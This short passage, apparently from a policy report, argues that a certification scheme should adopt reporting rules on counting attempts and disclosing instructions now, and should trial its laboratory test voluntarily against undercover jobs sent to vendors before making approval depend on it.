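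These are good reasons not to make approval depend on a laboratory test yet, but weaker reasons to postpone reporting rules. Counting attempts and disclosing instructions would remain useful whatever attacks come next, and reviewers could start checking for both almost immediately. Meanwhile, a scheme owner could run the laboratory test as a voluntary experiment with no pass mark and send undercover jobs to vendors that agreed to receive them. If the vendors that did best in the laboratory did no better than others on the undercover jobs, the scheme owner would learn that the test did not work, and would learn it before any buyer had relied on the results.
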